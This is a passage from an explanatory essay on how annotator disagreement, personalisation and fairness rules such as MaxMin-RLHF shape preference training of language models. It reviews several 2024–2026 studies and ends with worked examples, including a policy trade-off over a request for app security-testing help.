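| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
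| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

Differences in noise and the amount of data may explain the results more simply. Averaging removes disagreement from the training data, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average of three ratings is also less noisy than one person's rating, which should help if much of the disagreement is error. The unanimous version may have done badly because only about 15% of the 1,761 responses had unanimous ratings, which left it little data. The experiment is therefore a good argument against discarding contested items, but weaker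 evidence that the disagreement itself helped.

The effect also depended on the rating scale. It was −0.242 on the five-point scale, −0.225 when the scale was reduced to three points, and −0.198 when it was reduced to two. The two-point version excluded neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. People within each group also disagreed considerably.

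These comparisons depend on GPT-4o mini's ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if social groups understand emotional awareness differently, a higher score may only mean that a model is closer to the standard GPT-4o mini applies. The study shows that choices about raters and data processing affect a model's behaviour, but not that the resulting model suits more people, because nobody asked the different groups to rate the trained models.

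### Variation as an end in itself

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"), Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue that variation in people's labels has value in itself, whether or not keeping it improves benchmark scores. They describe how researchers in language processing first treated disagreement as noise, then as a signal that could improve their models. Both views judge disagreement by its effect on performance. Xu and colleagues think this is no longer enough, because people now ask chatbots for advice and the answers can influence their decisions and political beliefs. If preference data is how people's values enter these systems, reducing the data to one label makes people appear to agree when they did not.

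They want to keep variation that comes from real ambiguity or from differences between people, but not errors caused by careless answers, misread instructions or faulty forms. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce these errors. They accept that errors are hard to separate from this variation, and that annotators' explanations help but do not settle every case.

This difficulty weakens the argument in practice. If we should protect variation because it expresses people's values, we need some reason to think a particular disagreement expresses them. In one of their examples, researchers asked 100 people whether "Technological advances generally come in waves" implies that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 were unsure, and one saw a contradiction. The disagreement is reasonable, but it concerns the meaning of a sentence rather than anyone's values.

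Their practical proposals are easier to defend, because developers can record disagreement without acting on every vote. They ask dataset builders to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, publish each person's label, and collect ratings and written judgements as well as choices. They also want to keep ties, since two options may be equally good or impossible to compare. Publishing the votes would let other researchers try a different method later, because individual votes can't be recovered from a majority label.

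Xu and colleagues also recognise that some situations require one decision. A court has to issue a binding ruling even when its judges disagree, but it can publish the dissenting opinions. In the same way, an AI system could give one answer while recording the arguments against it.

### More than one acceptable answer

Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If training rewards only the more popular date, it may teach the model that the other is wrong, although both have a historical basis.

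The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts about local issues, such as religion or language at work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one response. The third response listed was the single winner for only 14 prompts, but a majority of its judges accepted it for 73.

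The 79% figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of responses, and if they had done so at random, a majority would have accepted more than one response for about 80% of the prompts. The numbers therefore show that people found most responses acceptable, but not that the responses reflected different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives. For example, some accepted a response about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice, although another response had more votes.

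Chua and colleagues do not claim to have measured how common the problem is in Malaysia, and they did not train a reward model. A reward model can give two responses similarly high scores, so it does not have to discard the runner-up. Developers lose the runner-up when they keep only one winner, or train the language model so strongly that it almost always produces the top response.

Their study is still a good reason to ask whether responses are acceptable as well as which is best. A 60% to 40% vote between A and B is a minor conflict if nearly everyone accepts both, but a much more serious one if each side finds the other's choice unacceptable. A better response can also resolve some conflicts. For example, an answer that gave both dates and explained what happened in each year would probably satisfy people who disagreed about which date to give.

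### A different answer for each person

If people want different things, a chatbot could give them different answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want more caveats. A model trained on the majority's choice will suit most people on this point, but people also differ about things like formality and detail. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three independent preferences, only 22% would be in the majority on all three.

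Gârbacea argues that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making the model worse for anyone else. In support, she cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. However, the gains have been small in tests on real people's choices between chatbot responses. Her argument also assumes that the system predicts preferences correctly and that each answer affects only the person who reads it.

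Even accurate personalisation could reinforce a user's existing views. Someone who dislikes a political party may prefer answers that criticise it, and a chatbot that always provides them will make arguments in the party's favour harder to find. People also revise their values when they meet unfamiliar ideas, so satisfying their current preferences too well could give them fewer reasons to reconsider. Gârbacea replies that systems can deliberately include other viewpoints, and that many people would rather not see only views they already share. She adds that a single model for everyone could make people's opinions more alike. These replies are reasonable, but somebody would still have to decide how much disagreement to show people who have not asked for it.

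Personalisation also raises privacy problems because it requires information about the user, and systems can infer political views, health problems or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless. The past choices and written explanations that help prediction most can also reveal a great deal. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little as possible and letting people see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. A user could also choose a setting for shorter answers, which would reveal much less than a long record of conversations.

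The strongest objection is that other people may bear the cost of an answer. Gârbacea therefore limits what a system should personalise:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Facts, safety-critical information, content that could harm others |

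This division is sensible, but people disagree about which requests are dangerous and which political claims are factual, so they still have to decide collectively where personalisation should stop. Gârbacea suggests setting these limits through open deliberation, with a right to challenge them.

### The average and the worst-off group

Developers can make collective decisions more openly by choosing a rule in advance. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The method sorts people's choices into groups and learns a reward model for each. It then trains one language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

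In their main example, a majority of users cares only that film reviews are positive, while a minority cares only that they are short. The researchers found that standard training produced very positive reviews but did not account for the minority's preference for short ones. The invented scores below illustrate two possible rules for deciding such a case when the majority is 80% of users.

| Response | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average | Lowest score |
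|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and enthusiastic | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| B: short and fairly positive | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| C: very short and neutral | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

Maximising the average selects A. Protecting the worst-off group selects B, which gives each member of the majority 3 fewer points and each member of the minority 5 more. Maximising the average would also select B if the minority made up more than 37.5% of users. The worst-off rule would select B even if only one user in a thousand wanted short reviews, because it does not depend on group size.

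Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a model produced by standard training must serve a group less well than a model trained only for that group. The minimum gap is larger for smaller groups and for those with more distinctive preferences. Their own method also trains one model for everyone, so it changes which groups are served less well but cannot remove the conflict between them.

The worst-off rule also has a technical problem, because it needs scores that are comparable between groups. Adding 10 points to all of the minority's scores would not change any predicted choice under the Bradley–Terry model. But the lowest scores for A, B and C would then be 10, 7 and 2, so the rule would select A. The average would still select A, because adding the same amount to every response does not change their order, but multiplying one group's scores could change which response has the highest average.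 Developers who use either rule therefore need a convention for comparing groups, such as measuring how much each response improves on the starting model's answer, and that convention is itself a judgement about fairness.

They also have to define the groups. If the minority in the film example included both people who want short reviews and people who want detailed ones, its average score could look acceptable even though half its members were unhappy. Neither rule counts people who are affected by an answer but are not users or annotators.

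### A wrong answer, a long answer and a risky request

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong method for a number theory problem, and three of five annotators prefer it to a correct but less confident answer. Removing the mistaken labels is the right aim here, even though they are the majority. A reliability estimate might identify the two dissenters as experts if they had agreed with others on easier questions, but it would underrate them if most annotators often fell for confident errors. Checking the mathematics is safer than any method based on votes. The original votes are worth keeping as evidence that people find the error convincing, but there is no reason to personalise the answer or to protect a group that prefers the wrong one.

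If three of five annotators prefer a short explanation and two prefer a long one, none of them has to be wrong, and removing the two votes would lose useful information. The developer can let each user choose a length, or learn the user's preference from their requests, because the choice has little effect on anyone else. New users still need a default. The majority's choice is reasonable if most people find both versions acceptable, but a medium-length answer may be better if each side strongly dislikes the other's choice.

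Suppose a user asks for detailed steps to find security flaws in an app. Three annotators want the chatbot to help, since security researchers do this work legitimately. Two want it to refuse, because the user might attack the app. Assume all five would give the same answers tomorrow, and a reward model can predict every person's preference perfectly.

Personalisation would give the instructions to everyone who wants them, including attackers. Following the majority would do the same, and the people whose data an attacker might steal would have no vote. Protecting the worst-off group could lead to refusal if the developer counts the app's users as a group, or to compliance if the developer counts only the people making requests. The developer cannot decide which of these groups should count by predicting annotators' preferences more accurately.

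Information about the likely consequences would help more. Suppose 1,000 people make this request. Of these, 980 gain one unit of benefit each, and the other 20 each use the answer to carry out an attack. If each attack causes 20 units of harm, helping everyone produces a net benefit of 580 units. If each causes 100, it produces a net loss of 1,020. The annotators might vote three to two in either case, so their votes do not show which case is real.

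Even with reliable figures for benefit and harm, someone would have to decide whether benefits to many users can justify serious harm to a few other people, how much risk is acceptable, and how to treat honest researchers who cannot prove who they are. The developer might refuse, give only general advice about making apps safer, or offer detailed help to people who verify their work. Whichever policy it adopts, it could publish its reasons and record the objections, as a court does. Annotators could then answer two questions: whether a response follows the policy, and whether they agree with the policy. Disagreement on the first question would show where the policy is unclear or misapplied, while disagreement on the second would give the developer a reason to reconsider it.
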